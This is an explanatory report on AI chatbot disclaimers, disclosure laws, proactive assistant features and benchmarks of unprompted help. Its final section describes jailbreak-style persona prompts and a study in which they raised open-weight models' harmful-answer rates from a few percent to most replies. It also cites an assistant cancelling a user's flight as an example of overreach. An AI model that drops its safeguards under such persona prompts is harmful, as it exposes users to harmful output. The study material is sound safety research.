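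The wording of a prompt alone can greatly change how often a model gives warnings. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, a study of questions about Kawasaki disease, Gemini 1.5 gave cautionary statements in 69.3% of replies with no special prompt and 20.0% with one style of prompt. GPT-4o's rate with that style was 1.3%. With another style, all three models tested gave them in around 70% or more of replies. A trained tendency to give warnings can therefore remain in a model's weights but seldom appear in its replies.

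Newer models haven't uniformly dropped disclaimers either. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested advice on low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of replies to written questions, including every such reply from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For questions with images, the rate was 28% overall and zero for those two models. This part of the test included only 50 replies across all the models, but the pattern is worrying if it holds, because users can't easily check a model's reading of a scan.

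### Notices on the screen and in the law

A product can show a disclaimer without involving the model. A line under the text box saying that AI can make mistakes always appears, regardless of the model's weights or system prompt. People who test through the API or receive a copied reply won't see it. A tester who looks only at replies could therefore conclude that an assistant never identifies itself as an AI, even though its users see a notice throughout the conversation.

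Some governments now require notice that a chatbot is an AI:

- New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. The operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues.
- California's companion chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours, along with a suggestion to take a break.
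- Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, not just companions. Providers must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies from 2 August 2026.

These duties fall on companies, and a company can meet them with a banner and a timer. The three-hour reminder is especially suited to the interface because a model has no clock and works only from the text it receives. The laws could still affect training if a company decides that its model's replies should disclose that it is an AI when a user asks. But an AI disclaimer in a reply isn't evidence that the law required it, and ChatGPT's stock phrase is years older than any of these duties.

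### Useful warning or boilerplate

The main argument for disclaimers is that fluent answers lead people to trust them too much. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab has warned that people may believe health information too readily when the disclaimer is missing. The evidence that disclaimers change behaviour is mixed. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers seemed to have little effect on users, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

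Critics call the warnings boilerplate, meaning text that is the same whatever the question. Suppose one answer in ten is harmful. If every answer has a disclaimer, an answer with a disclaimer still has a 10% chance of being harmful, so the reader has learned nothing about that answer from the disclaimer. If the disclaimer appears on 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, an answer with a disclaimer has a 50% chance of being harmful, and the reader has good reason to check it.

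At least one model's disclaimers looked more like the first case. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers were potentially harmful and how often they included a disclaimer. Ten cases are too few to be conclusive, but these disclaimers gave users little help in telling which answers to distrust.

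Referrals did better in Reis and colleagues' study, where all four models gave stronger advice to see a doctor as the cases became more urgent. Only 26 of Claude Sonnet 4's 227 replies lacked a clear recommendation to see a professional, and none of those was for a high-urgency case. This supports putting the general reminder about AI in the interface and using the reply for a warning that fits the user's situation. Advice to have a mole examined soon is more useful to someone whose mole has changed shape in the past month than a reminder that a chatbot isn't a doctor.

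## Why chatbots seldom speak first

In an ordinary chat product, the model runs only when the user sends a message, so it cannot speak first. A chatbot that starts conversations needs a timer or something similar. A companion app likewise needs a timer to remind its users every three hours that it is an AI.

In pseudocode, which is a program written in plain words, an ordinary chat works like this:

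```
repeat forever:
    wait until the user sends a message
    add the message to the conversation
    reply = model(conversation)
    add the reply to the conversation and display it
```

The program does the waiting. To let the chatbot speak first, a developer gives the program other reasons to stop waiting:

```
repeat forever:
    wait until the user sends a message, or it is 8:00, or an email arrives
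    add a note of what happened to the conversation
    reply = model(conversation)
    if the reply is not "nothing to report":
        add the reply to the conversation and display it
```

Both programs call a model with the same weights, but only the second can greet its user at 8:00. The quality of the greeting the model would write makes no difference to this. The second program also uses the model's output to determine whether there is anything worth saying.

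### When ChatGPT seemed to write first

In September 2024 a Reddit user called SentuBill opened ChatGPT and found a new conversation that began with a message from the chatbot: "How was your first week at high school? Did you settle in well?" SentuBill asked whether ChatGPT had just messaged first, and it replied, "Yes, I did!" Several other people reported similar experiences, and one shared a video of ChatGPT talking as soon as voice mode came on.

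Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* (2024) at first treated this as a possible trial of a new feature. OpenAI then told the magazine that this was a bug it had fixed. The model was responding to a message that "didn't send properly and appeared blank", so it gave a generic reply or drew on ChatGPT's memory of the user.

If that is right, ChatGPT only appeared to speak first, because the text the model received had an empty user message before the reply. The model had nothing to answer and presumably had a stored memory about the user starting high school, so a question about school was a reasonable way to continue. The later "Yes, I did!" adds no evidence that ChatGPT spoke first, because that reply was based only on the conversation, in which the first words were the model's own.

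OpenAI hadn't meant ChatGPT to start conversations, but the bug caused a stray call to the model, which was enough to produce a friendly, personal opening. This showed that the model could already write such a message and that the program had only lacked a trigger to call it.

### Products with a timer or a trigger

Since then, companies have added such calls on purpose. Their products differ in what starts the model and in who picks the subject.

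| Product | What calls the model | Who picks the subject | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | A set time, or an event in a connected app | Usually the user, in advance | Available on free and paid plans; event triggers from Plus upwards |
| ChatGPT Pulse | A nightly run | ChatGPT, from past chats, memory and feedback | Withdrawn in favour of scheduled tasks |
| Follow-ups from Meta's custom chatbots | A rule about the user's recent messages | The chatbot, from earlier conversations | In testing in July 2025 |
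| ChatGPT dots | Scheduled checks and continuing work between conversations | The user's goals, plus whatever the dot finds | On Plus, Pro and Business plans worldwide since December 2026 |

Scheduled tasks came first, in January 2025. Fortune (2025) gave as examples a daily reminder to practise guitar and a summary of the financial news when the market closes. The user isn't present when such a message is due but asked for it earlier, so the chatbot is following an instruction more than taking the initiative.

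OpenAI has since added more kinds of trigger, described in its *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. A monitoring task can check Gmail every hour for news of a package and notify the user only when it arrives, so most of its runs produce no message. Other tasks start when an email comes in, when someone posts in a Slack channel, or when a programmer's proposed change on GitHub is updated. Once set up, these event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day without the user typing anything.

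When someone connects a financial account, ChatGPT may create one of these tasks, a weekly finances update, without being asked. OpenAI's help page has an entry for people who wonder where the update came from.

Few people seem to have used scheduled tasks at first. In Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, the writer admitted they had never thought to ask ChatGPT to do something later, and suspected that many readers hadn't either. A chatbot can therefore stay silent even when its product has a timer, because the user doesn't know to set it.

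Pulse went further because it didn't need the user to name a subject. OpenAI launched it for Pro subscribers in September 2025 with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". Each night ChatGPT looked through the user's memories, past chats and feedback, did some research, and presented the results the next morning as cards. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), a student planning time off in Taiwan says they got advice they would never have looked for, on matching breaks to the release of train tickets. OpenAI also warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished.

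Many of the students who tested Pulse began to find it useful only after they told it what they wanted to see. OpenAI drew a similar lesson when it withdrew the product, writing in *ChatGPT Pulse* that proactive features work best when they are personal, lead to action and let the user steer. People who liked the morning cards can instead ask for a daily briefing as a scheduled task, which moves part of the initiative back to the user.

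In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training the custom chatbots people build in its AI Studio to send unprompted follow-up messages. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), the project, known as Omni, was meant to increase re-engagement and retention. The Decoder reported that a chatbot could send only one follow-up, and only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days.

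A program can enforce both limits by counting messages, so the model doesn't need information about them. The wording of the follow-up depends on the model, and Meta was working on this with Alignerr, a data-labelling company. Besides the interface rules on when a chatbot could write, the project therefore probably included training that shaped what it wrote.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, can use the same design. To send the message "How did the interview go?", an app needs only a stored memory, a timer and one call to the model. The model doesn't have to run between the last exchange and that call, though the user might get the impression that the chatbot had been wondering about the interview all day.

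Dots are OpenAI's most ambitious attempt so far at a chatbot that takes the initiative. They are agents that keep working between conversations, each with its own computer in the cloud. The user gives a dot a goal, connects apps such as email, and sets what it may do alone. Between conversations, a dot can review those apps and run scheduled checks. This research is read-only (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). Since late October, dots have also been able to text Pro users in the US. For example, a dot can text a user when the price of a product drops (Sood, 2026, *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade*).

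Some of the help goes beyond what the user requested. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. This is the company's own example, without figures on how often dots find such savings or bother people needlessly.

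Dots also allow a rough comparison between two interfaces. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), they run on GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the Pro reasoning option in ChatGPT's ordinary chat. In the chat window the model runs after the user writes, but as a dot it can text the user first. The two versions may differ in their hidden instructions, and perhaps in their weights, but neither difference would let the chat version text first without a program to call it.

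Cost is one reason these features arrived late and started small. Suppose someone sends ten messages a day, and the product also runs the model every hour to look for news, adding 24 calls. If only one of those finds anything, the company pays for 34 calls to deliver 11 messages. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said dots were limited to Pro subscribers at first partly because of the computing power they need. OpenAI attributes the wider release in December to better efficiency.

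It is not yet clear how many people want chatbots that speak first. Siegler (2026) reports in *Profoundly Proactive* that Meta's personal assistant, Muse, was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, but also finds that most people have no idea what to do with such assistants.

### Suggested openings

A simpler approach is to help the user begin. Many chatbots show a few prewritten questions above an empty text box. Clicking one sends it as the user's message, so the user still starts the conversation but doesn't have to write the opening question.

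*ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that ByteDance has deployed in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. About 20% of people who opened the chatbot left without starting a conversation. The paper calls this the first-message barrier and attributes it to users who have a vague need but don't know what to ask.

Their system, ICEBREAKER, works in two steps. It first picks out the interests most likely to draw the user back. One network turns the user's history and profile into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a short summary of each past conversation. The score of a summary is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is highest when they point in the same direction:

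score(user, summary) = cos(user's numbers, summary's numbers)

If a user returned to the same specific interest in a later conversation, the networks are trained to score the earlier summary higher than summaries of subjects the user dropped or of other people's conversations. The system keeps summaries that score above a threshold, which is higher for more active users.

A language model then writes a short list of opening questions based on those interests. It first learns from examples written by a stronger model, and then from preferences between lists, using DPO. No person compares the lists. The software ranks them by

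V = U + λD

U is the average predicted appeal of the questions. A question's appeal combines the chance that this user will respond to it with the number of conversations likely to follow. D measures how much the questions differ from one another, and λ sets the weight given to D. Without the second term, a comparable model produced much more repetitive suggestions.

In one printed example, a user's history included anime wallpapers, a beginner's guide to cosplay and the translation of a Latin article. The older system suggested "How to spend a fulfilling vacation?" ICEBREAKER left out the Latin article and suggested "Which One Piece character is beginner-friendly to cosplay?", a question about a popular anime series.

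The team compared ICEBREAKER with the older suggestions in a live test that lasted more than a month. Clicks on the suggestions rose by 9.4%. The number of days on which people used the product rose by 0.18%, conversations per user by 0.16%, and the share of users who started a conversation by 0.13%. (The abstract gives the first two figures as 94.25% and 1.84%, but the results table and the introduction give them per thousand, which makes them ten times smaller.)

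ICEBREAKER therefore had a tiny effect on the first-message barrier. If 800 of every 1,000 users would have started a conversation with the older suggestions, about 801 did so with ICEBREAKER. One in a thousand is still a lot of people at that scale, and the comparison doesn't show what would happen without any suggestions. But most of the extra clicks must have come from people who would have written something anyway, so suggestions seem to affect how people start a conversation much more than whether they start one.

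The system also learns from clicks and return visits, which are not the same as usefulness. Its suggestions leaned towards psychology, entertainment, and anime, comics and games, which Zheng and colleagues describe as easy to engage with. It might be little help with a dull but important question about a tax form.

### What a model writes when nobody has asked for anything

A trigger causes a model to run, but what the model writes next depends on the rest of the text it receives. The most important part of that text is the chat template's last marker, which indicates whose turn is starting.

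*Magpie* shows what happens when the text stops at the start of the user's turn. A chat template puts one set of markers before the user's request and another after it, so the full input is

x = T₁ + q + T₂

where q is the request, T₁ opens the user's turn, and T₂ closes it and opens the assistant's. *Magpie* (2024) describes giving a trained assistant only T₁. With no request to answer, the model writes one itself, something like "What material should I use to build a nest?" Adding T₂ then gets an answer from the same model.

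The method produces training data without human writers. Models fine-tuned on it did better than models fine-tuned on earlier public datasets, and Llama 3 models that also had preference training on such data beat a version of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions. Benchmark scores only indirectly test whether the generated requests resemble what people ask, but the requests were at least good enough to train on. Post-training had not removed the models' ability to open a conversation, but the usual template never has them write the opening message.

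Since October 2026, OpenAI's programming tool Codex has been able to suggest the user's next message in the input box after each reply. Users can accept a suggestion with the Tab key and edit it, but they must send the message themselves.

A model can also run without a user's request if it has tools and a memory and is called again every time it finishes. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) tested this with agents that had no task, alternated between reasoning and acting, and received their own feedback. The agents stayed active and showed patterns that were consistent across models and runs, including reflection on their own thinking.

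The results may help predict what an agent does when it runs out of work or has an unclear goal. They are weaker evidence about initiative, because the loop always required another step, so the model could hardly avoid doing something. An agent that starts a project under those conditions might not interrupt a person to propose one. A better test for a chatbot would let it answer "nothing to report" and count how often it did.

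Starting a conversation also means leading it for a while, which users normally do and assistants do badly. Real users phrase requests oddly, put in partial effort and refine what they want as they go. Researchers often simulate them by prompting an assistant model to act as a user, but Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistants made worse simulated users. They trained separate models to play the user, and these behaved more like people. In simulated coding and mathematics conversations with these user models, GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

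This is consistent with *Magpie*, because writing one plausible request is easier than behaving like a person over several turns. *Magpie* also puts the model directly in the user's turn, whereas a prompted simulator is still an assistant told to play someone else, and it probably keeps an assistant's tidiness and patience. The finding fits the experiment by Suh and colleagues too, in which an assistant learned more from a simulator trained on real users' messages.

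Better assistants are worse at imitating users, which suggests that post-training makes a model talk less like a user. It might also make the model more likely to let the user lead, but that is a guess, because Naous and colleagues measured how well models imitate people, not how often an assistant raises a subject of its own.

### Voice models that listen while they speak

Strict turn-taking between user and chatbot is loosening. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 has been able since October 2026 to start answering in ChatGPT while it is still thinking or searching, then add what it finds without another prompt. It still does this only after the user sends a message.

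Some voice models run continuously during a conversation instead of waiting for each message. Many times a second, even while the user is silent, such a model takes in a short slice of sound and produces a slice of speech or silence. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, works this way. Because silence is a possible output at every step, training can shape when the model starts speaking, how long a pause it allows and whether it talks over the user.

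Simpler voice products keep the older loop and add a detector that calls the model when the user seems to have stopped talking. If such an assistant cuts people off, the detector may be the cause, in which case retraining the language model wouldn't help. With a model like Moshi, the same interruptions could come from the weights, and a listener couldn't tell which was the cause.

Even a model that listens continuously can do so only while a voice session is open. It could greet the user before they speak, but only the product could place a call to them.

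## Raising useful matters the user did not ask about

Suppose a user mentions that their passport has expired and, a few messages later, asks what time they fly to Tokyo on Friday. An assistant could reply "7:40 a.m." and stop, or it could add that the passport isn't valid for the trip. The user's message already calls the model, so the interface doesn't need a timer or other trigger to start it. The question has one clear answer, so the model has nothing to clarify. The better reply depends on whether the model connects the two facts and mentions the problem.

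### Three kinds of unstated need

Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, tested this ability in 16 models with 198 invented dialogues. They scored replies at 624 points, which they call triggers, where the user had revealed enough for the assistant to add something useful. The triggers are of three kinds:

- **Emergent** (201 triggers, early in the dialogue): the assistant has to infer a need from one detail, such as the expired passport.
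- **Critical** (232, in the middle): it has to combine several details. If the user has also said that a new passport takes ten days and that the hotel allows cancellations until Wednesday, the assistant could point out that they need to decide by Wednesday.
- **Recovery** (191, near the end): the user has indicated that the task is finished, and the assistant has to add something useful based on an earlier detail. One user signs off by saying they will load the car for an event the next day. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the equipment they need first comes out first. "Drive safe" fails, as does any general offer of more help.

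One model plans each dialogue. It lets the user reveal at most one main detail per message and writes the scoring criteria before the assistant replies. A second model writes the user's messages in one of 24 styles, some terse and some chatty. The assistant receives only the conversation. The team generated the dialogues once, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, then had each tested model rewrite the replies at the triggers. GPT-5.4 marked every reply as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. These are the pass rates:

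| Model | Emergent | Critical | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 44.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.8% | 51.4% | 15.4% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 53.2% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.2% | 48.3% | 10.5% |
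| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.9% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.7% | 37.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20.4% | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.4% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 8B | 25.9% | 6.9% | 1.0% |

Most of the stronger models detected a single telling detail about two-thirds of the time. Every model except Qwen2.5 7B did worst on Recovery. The team ran the models without their consumer apps or any memory system, so most of the differences between them probably come from their weights.

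The benchmark scores only moments when there is something useful to add. A model that added a suggestion to every reply would lose no points for the needless ones, so a high score doesn't show that a model makes suggestions only when they are useful.

### After the task is finished

Harfi and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on six standard tests of science, coding, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The average correlation was 0.80 for Emergent and 0.86 for Critical, but only 0.51 for Recovery. For example, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.5 on one coding test and came within four points of it on a second coding test and a mathematics test, but passed a fifth as many Recovery triggers.

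In 1,079 Recovery failures by eight of the models, 44% of the replies were pleasant sign-offs, 45% repeated work the user had already accepted, and only 4% made a suggestion that was too general. This suggests that the models were mostly treating the conversation as over, rather than trying to help and failing. Standard tests stop at the right answer, so they can't measure what a model does next. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the cause, because for 15 of the 16 models the pass rate didn't fall as the relevant detail got further back in the conversation.

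The correlation may be weak partly because most models scored below 20% on Recovery. When scores are close together, small random differences have a large effect on the ranking.

Harfi and colleagues conclude that the low scores reflect the models' default behaviour rather than a limit on their ability. To support this, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring criteria for each Recovery trigger and had it reply again. Human raters preferred the new reply to the original in 80% of 144 comparisons. But the criteria were specific to each conversation and probably hinted at what to mention. The result shows that the model can write a good remark when guided, but not that it can find the matter itself. The raters also had to choose the reply that was "more helpful and proactive", which favours replies that volunteer more.

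GPT-5.5's lead is also less secure than it looks in the table, because the judge was another OpenAI model. On a smaller set of dialogues, with half marks for partial passes, GPT-5.5's lead over the next model on Recovery was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6.

### Asking now for a later task

Sometimes it is useful for an assistant to ask a question whose answer will help only in a later conversation. Suppose a user dislikes crowded, noisy events but has never said so. If an assistant that manages their calendar asks about this while booking a dinner, it can decline a noisy party next month when the user isn't there to ask. This differs from an ordinary clarifying question because the assistant can book the dinner without the answer.

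*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 20 invented users who have 284 unstated preferences in total. Each model first helped a user with about 28 everyday tasks and could ask questions as it went. It then did about 14 more tasks while the user was offline. Each of these tasks depended on one of the preferences, and the model's first relevant decision had to fit that preference. Every model had the full transcripts of the earlier sessions, so a poor memory system couldn't explain a failure.

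The table shows the percentage of later tasks that each model got right under four conditions:

| Model | No instruction to ask | Told it may ask | Told to ask once per session | Given the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 96.7 |
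| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 93.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 93.0 |

Differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the jump in the last column is far too large for that. The models could nearly always act on a preference they had been given, but they seldom discovered one on their own.

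Permission to ask had little effect on most models; only the two Gemini models asked about lasting preferences in a substantial share of sessions. The stronger instruction got seven of the eight models to ask about once per session, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched one of the hidden preferences. On average, a user answered about 25 questions and the model learned roughly two of their 14 or so preferences. Few people would put up with that, since each extra question takes effort to answer.

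The test may make the questions look worse than they were. When a question didn't match a preference on the list, the simulated user replied that they had no strong view. A real person has far more than 14 preferences and might have given a useful answer. The researchers also chose preferences that go against what a sensible assistant would do by default, which makes them hard to guess. Even so, the prompts had a much larger effect on how often the models asked questions than on how well they chose them. Zhang, Bao and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary clarifying questions.

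### A program that weighs whether to speak

Instead of relying on the model's habits, a developer can build a program that has the model draft remarks and then decides whether to voice them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, did this for group chats, where it is often unclear whose turn it is. Their system, Inner Thoughts, works in five steps:

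1. **Trigger.** Ordinary code starts a cycle when someone sends a message or when nobody has written for ten seconds.
2. **Retrieval.** The language model sums up in one sentence what the last speaker meant. Code then compares the message and the summary with each stored memory and keeps the memories that score above 0.3.
3. **Drafting.** The language model writes several candidate remarks of under 15 words each. Some are quick reactions, and others draw on the retrieved memories.
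4. **Rating.** The language model gives reasons for and against voicing each remark, considering things like relevance, urgency and whether others have had a chance to speak. It then rates the remark from 1 to 5.
5. **Decision.** The system predicts whether the next turn is open to anyone or belongs to a particular person. If it is open, code voices the best remark that reaches a set threshold. If none does, the system either stays silent or, with a probability the developer chooses, voices a quick reaction. Interrupting someone else's turn has its own threshold.

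The score in the fourth step is

score = (1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅) × 1.02ᵐ

where p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities the model gives to each rating, and m is the number of steps since the AI last spoke. Suppose the model gives a remark an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 3. If the AI has just spoken, the score is 3.8. Liu and colleagues set up one chatbot as an "active contributor" with a threshold of 3.59, and another as a "selective participant" with a threshold of 4.09. The first would make this remark and the second would stay silent, although the same model wrote and rated it. Someone chatting with both would probably think that one model had more initiative, when the difference was a number in the code.

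Ten people compared pairs of simulated chats. They preferred Inner Thoughts 82% of the time over a system that predicted the next speaker and then wrote a reply from a fixed character description. The chats were casual conversations among AI characters, so the result is evidence that the method makes conversation more natural, but not that it would produce useful reminders.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, set out a more general way to make the decision. At each moment an assistant can stay silent, ask, assist (by offering information or a draft) or act. It should do something only if

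value of the best permitted action − value of silence > 0

One benefit of staying silent is that the chatbot can still raise the matter later. If the user asks for their flight time while giving a presentation, a reminder about their passport would work just as well an hour later and wouldn't distract them. But if they are about to pay for a non-refundable hotel, waiting could cost them money.

Inner Thoughts raises a remark's score by 2% for every step the AI has been quiet, so after four steps the selective chatbot would voice the remark that scored 3.8. In Tang and colleagues' framework, silence adds nothing to a remark's value. Raising the score after silence makes sense in a group chat, where people expect everyone to join in, but it would give an assistant a reason to speak that has nothing to do with the user's needs.

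The framework also keeps permission separate from the model's estimates. A ledger records what the user has authorised, and it changes only when the user verifiably gives or withdraws consent. An assistant could mention the expired passport without special permission, but it couldn't pay for a renewal just because the model estimated that the user would very likely approve. In a product, the model would estimate the user's needs and draft the help, while code would keep the ledger and block actions that need permission the user hasn't given. The framework synthesises earlier research and is not a finished product, and the hard part is estimating the values. An assistant that stays silent usually gets no feedback on whether its help was needed, but it gets feedback whenever a user rejects help it offers. Training on those reactions alone could teach it to offer help when people are likely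 to accept, and to miss others who need it.

### When unasked help gets in the way

People don't always welcome a useful suggestion. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, had 65 students write programs for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also offered suggestions. All the assistants used GPT-4o. Each student tried one of three proactive versions:

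| Version | Wait between suggestions | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 20 seconds | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the changed code | 20 seconds | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent suggestions | 5 seconds | 11.6% | 47% |

The frequent version also showed up to five suggestions at a time instead of three, and its prompts had less guidance. Students called it "distracting" and "annoying", though their programs still passed more tests than with ordinary chat. A company that measured only finished work might therefore keep a feature that half its users would rather turn off. Students opened more of its suggestions than students with the first version did (9.5 per task against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), though neither difference was statistically significant.

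All three versions used the same model, so a difference in weights can't explain why one was so much less popular. In the two better-liked versions, code held suggestions back while the student was typing and offered help straight away when a program produced an error. If the student started typing again before a suggestion was ready, the code discarded it. The kind of suggestion may matter too. Of the 69 suggestions that students formally accepted, 18 proposed new features and 18 pointed out hidden bugs, but only one explained existing code. Five of the six suggestions they rejected were about making code more efficient or better organised, which the exercise didn't reward.

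The students worked on set tasks for a short time, so the study can't show whether they would get used to the interruptions or grow more tired of them. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), which describes another proactive programming assistant, cites many earlier studies in which interruptions harmed people's memory, mood and progress on their work.

In a 2026 position paper, Kaur, Lyu and Shah apply a model from research on employees to AI, which suggests where the limits might lie. In this model, a job has a core of fixed duties where people should follow the rules, surrounded by an area where initiative is welcome because mistakes can be corrected. Beyond that is overreach, which causes conflict even when the intentions are good. By this standard, mentioning the expired passport is welcome initiative, because a user who has already renewed it loses only a few seconds. Cancelling the flight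 would be overreach. This is an argument by analogy, and users may draw the line elsewhere. Harfi and colleagues note that attitudes to unsolicited advice vary between cultures, but all their invented users were American.

### When the product hasn't supplied the facts

If the user mentioned the passport last month in a different chat, the model may receive only the question about the flight. In that case it can't bring up the passport, even if it otherwise would. To the user, who remembers mentioning it, the chatbot seems not to have bothered to think beyond the question.

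The study of programmers has the same complication, because the proactive assistants had access to the student's code and the ordinary chat assistant didn't. One student called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" because it lacked the context of the task. Some of the gain Chen and colleagues measured may therefore come from access to the code rather than from unprompted suggestions. Testing a chat assistant that had access to the code but waited for questions would have separated the two effects.

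When Wu and colleagues added the relevant preference to the text the model received, success rose by 62 to 77 percentage points with no change to the weights. If two products used the same model but only one had that preference on file, a user could easily conclude that this product had the more thoughtful model. But a memory feature can store only what comes up, and in the same experiment the models did badly even with complete transcripts because nobody had mentioned the preferences.

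Storing a fact isn't enough either, because the product also has to retrieve it at the right moment. In Inner Thoughts, a memory's score is

memory score = similarity × importance × 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of steps since the system last used the memory. Suppose a note about the passport has a similarity of 0.4 to the question about the flight, and an importance of 1. After five steps it scores 0.31, just above the cut-off of 0.3, and the model can mention it. After ten steps it scores 0.24, so the code leaves it out. The same model would seem attentive in the first case and careless in the second.

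Tang and colleagues point out that a chatbot may need no long memory to warn a user about an immediate hazard, and that a system that searches years of history only when told to is still just responding to requests. Missing context can't explain the Recovery scores in *ProactBench*, because the conversation contained the details the models needed.

A user can check which explanation fits by starting a new chat, stating that the passport has expired and then asking for the flight time. If the assistant now mentions the problem, the original chat probably lacked the fact. If it still gives only the time, the user can ask whether they need to sort anything out before the trip. If it mentions the passport only then, it was able to use the fact but didn't volunteer it. The four-way comparison could then help show whether the product's system prompt was the cause.

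## What role-play and jailbreak-style prompts can and cannot show

If an assistant never mentions a user's expired passport, the user could tell it to play a nosy travel agent. In that role, it may ask when the passport expires, bring up visas before the user does, and never say that it is an AI language model. People often argue that the chatbot could do all of this from the start, so the interface must have been holding the model back. They argue the same way from jailbreak-style prompts, which users write to make a model drop its limits.

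### What the prompt leaves unchanged

A role-play prompt only adds a message to the conversation. The model's weights and the product's system prompt stay the same. If the chatbot then drops a habit, such as adding disclaimers, the change can't show whether the habit came from the weights or the system prompt, because both were in place before and after.

The result even counts slightly against the popular argument, because the travel agent persona asked those questions with the whole interface still in place. A persona can't change what the interface does block, so the travel agent still can't start a conversation, although it can lead one.

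A persona can also remove a limit when a model is running outside a chat product. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) put harmful questions directly to three open-weight models, which gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. With persona prompts from an existing collection of jailbreaks, the rate was 65.3% to 88.5%. The direct questions came without a system prompt, so the models' restraint almost certainly came from post-training. The popular argument that a limit must come from the system prompt if a persona can remove it therefore does not hold for these models.

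A successful persona prompt shows that the model can produce the behaviour and that its default depends on the surrounding text. It is weaker evidence that the model can judge when the behaviour is needed. When Zhang, Bao and colleagues prompted a model to ask questions, it often did so even when a request was complete. A model playing a nosy travel agent may likewise ask every user about their passport, including those taking a train to the next town.

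### Testing one disclaimer

Suppose a user asks a chat app "Do you like rain?" and it replies, "As an AI language model, I don't have preferences." The user then asks it to answer as a lighthouse keeper, and it says that rain keeps the tourists away. The table gives invented results for four runs, each attempted 100 times, under two explanations of the original disclaimer.

| Run | Disclaimers if the weights are the cause | Disclaimers if the system prompt is the cause |
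|---|---|---|
| App, plain question | 80 | 80 |
| App, asked as a lighthouse keeper | 3 | 3 |
| API without a system prompt, plain question | 80 | 3 |
| API with the app's system prompt, plain question | 80 | 80 |

Asking the plain question through the API without a system prompt can distinguish between the two explanations, but the role-play run can't, because it gives the same result under both. The last run tests whether the copied system prompt accounts for the app's behavior.

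A real result might fall in between. If 40 replies had the disclaimer without the system prompt, both the weights and the prompt would be contributing. Even if 80 replies had it, the system prompt could also be enough to produce the disclaimer on its own. To test for that, the tester would have to add the prompt to a model that doesn't normally give the disclaimer.

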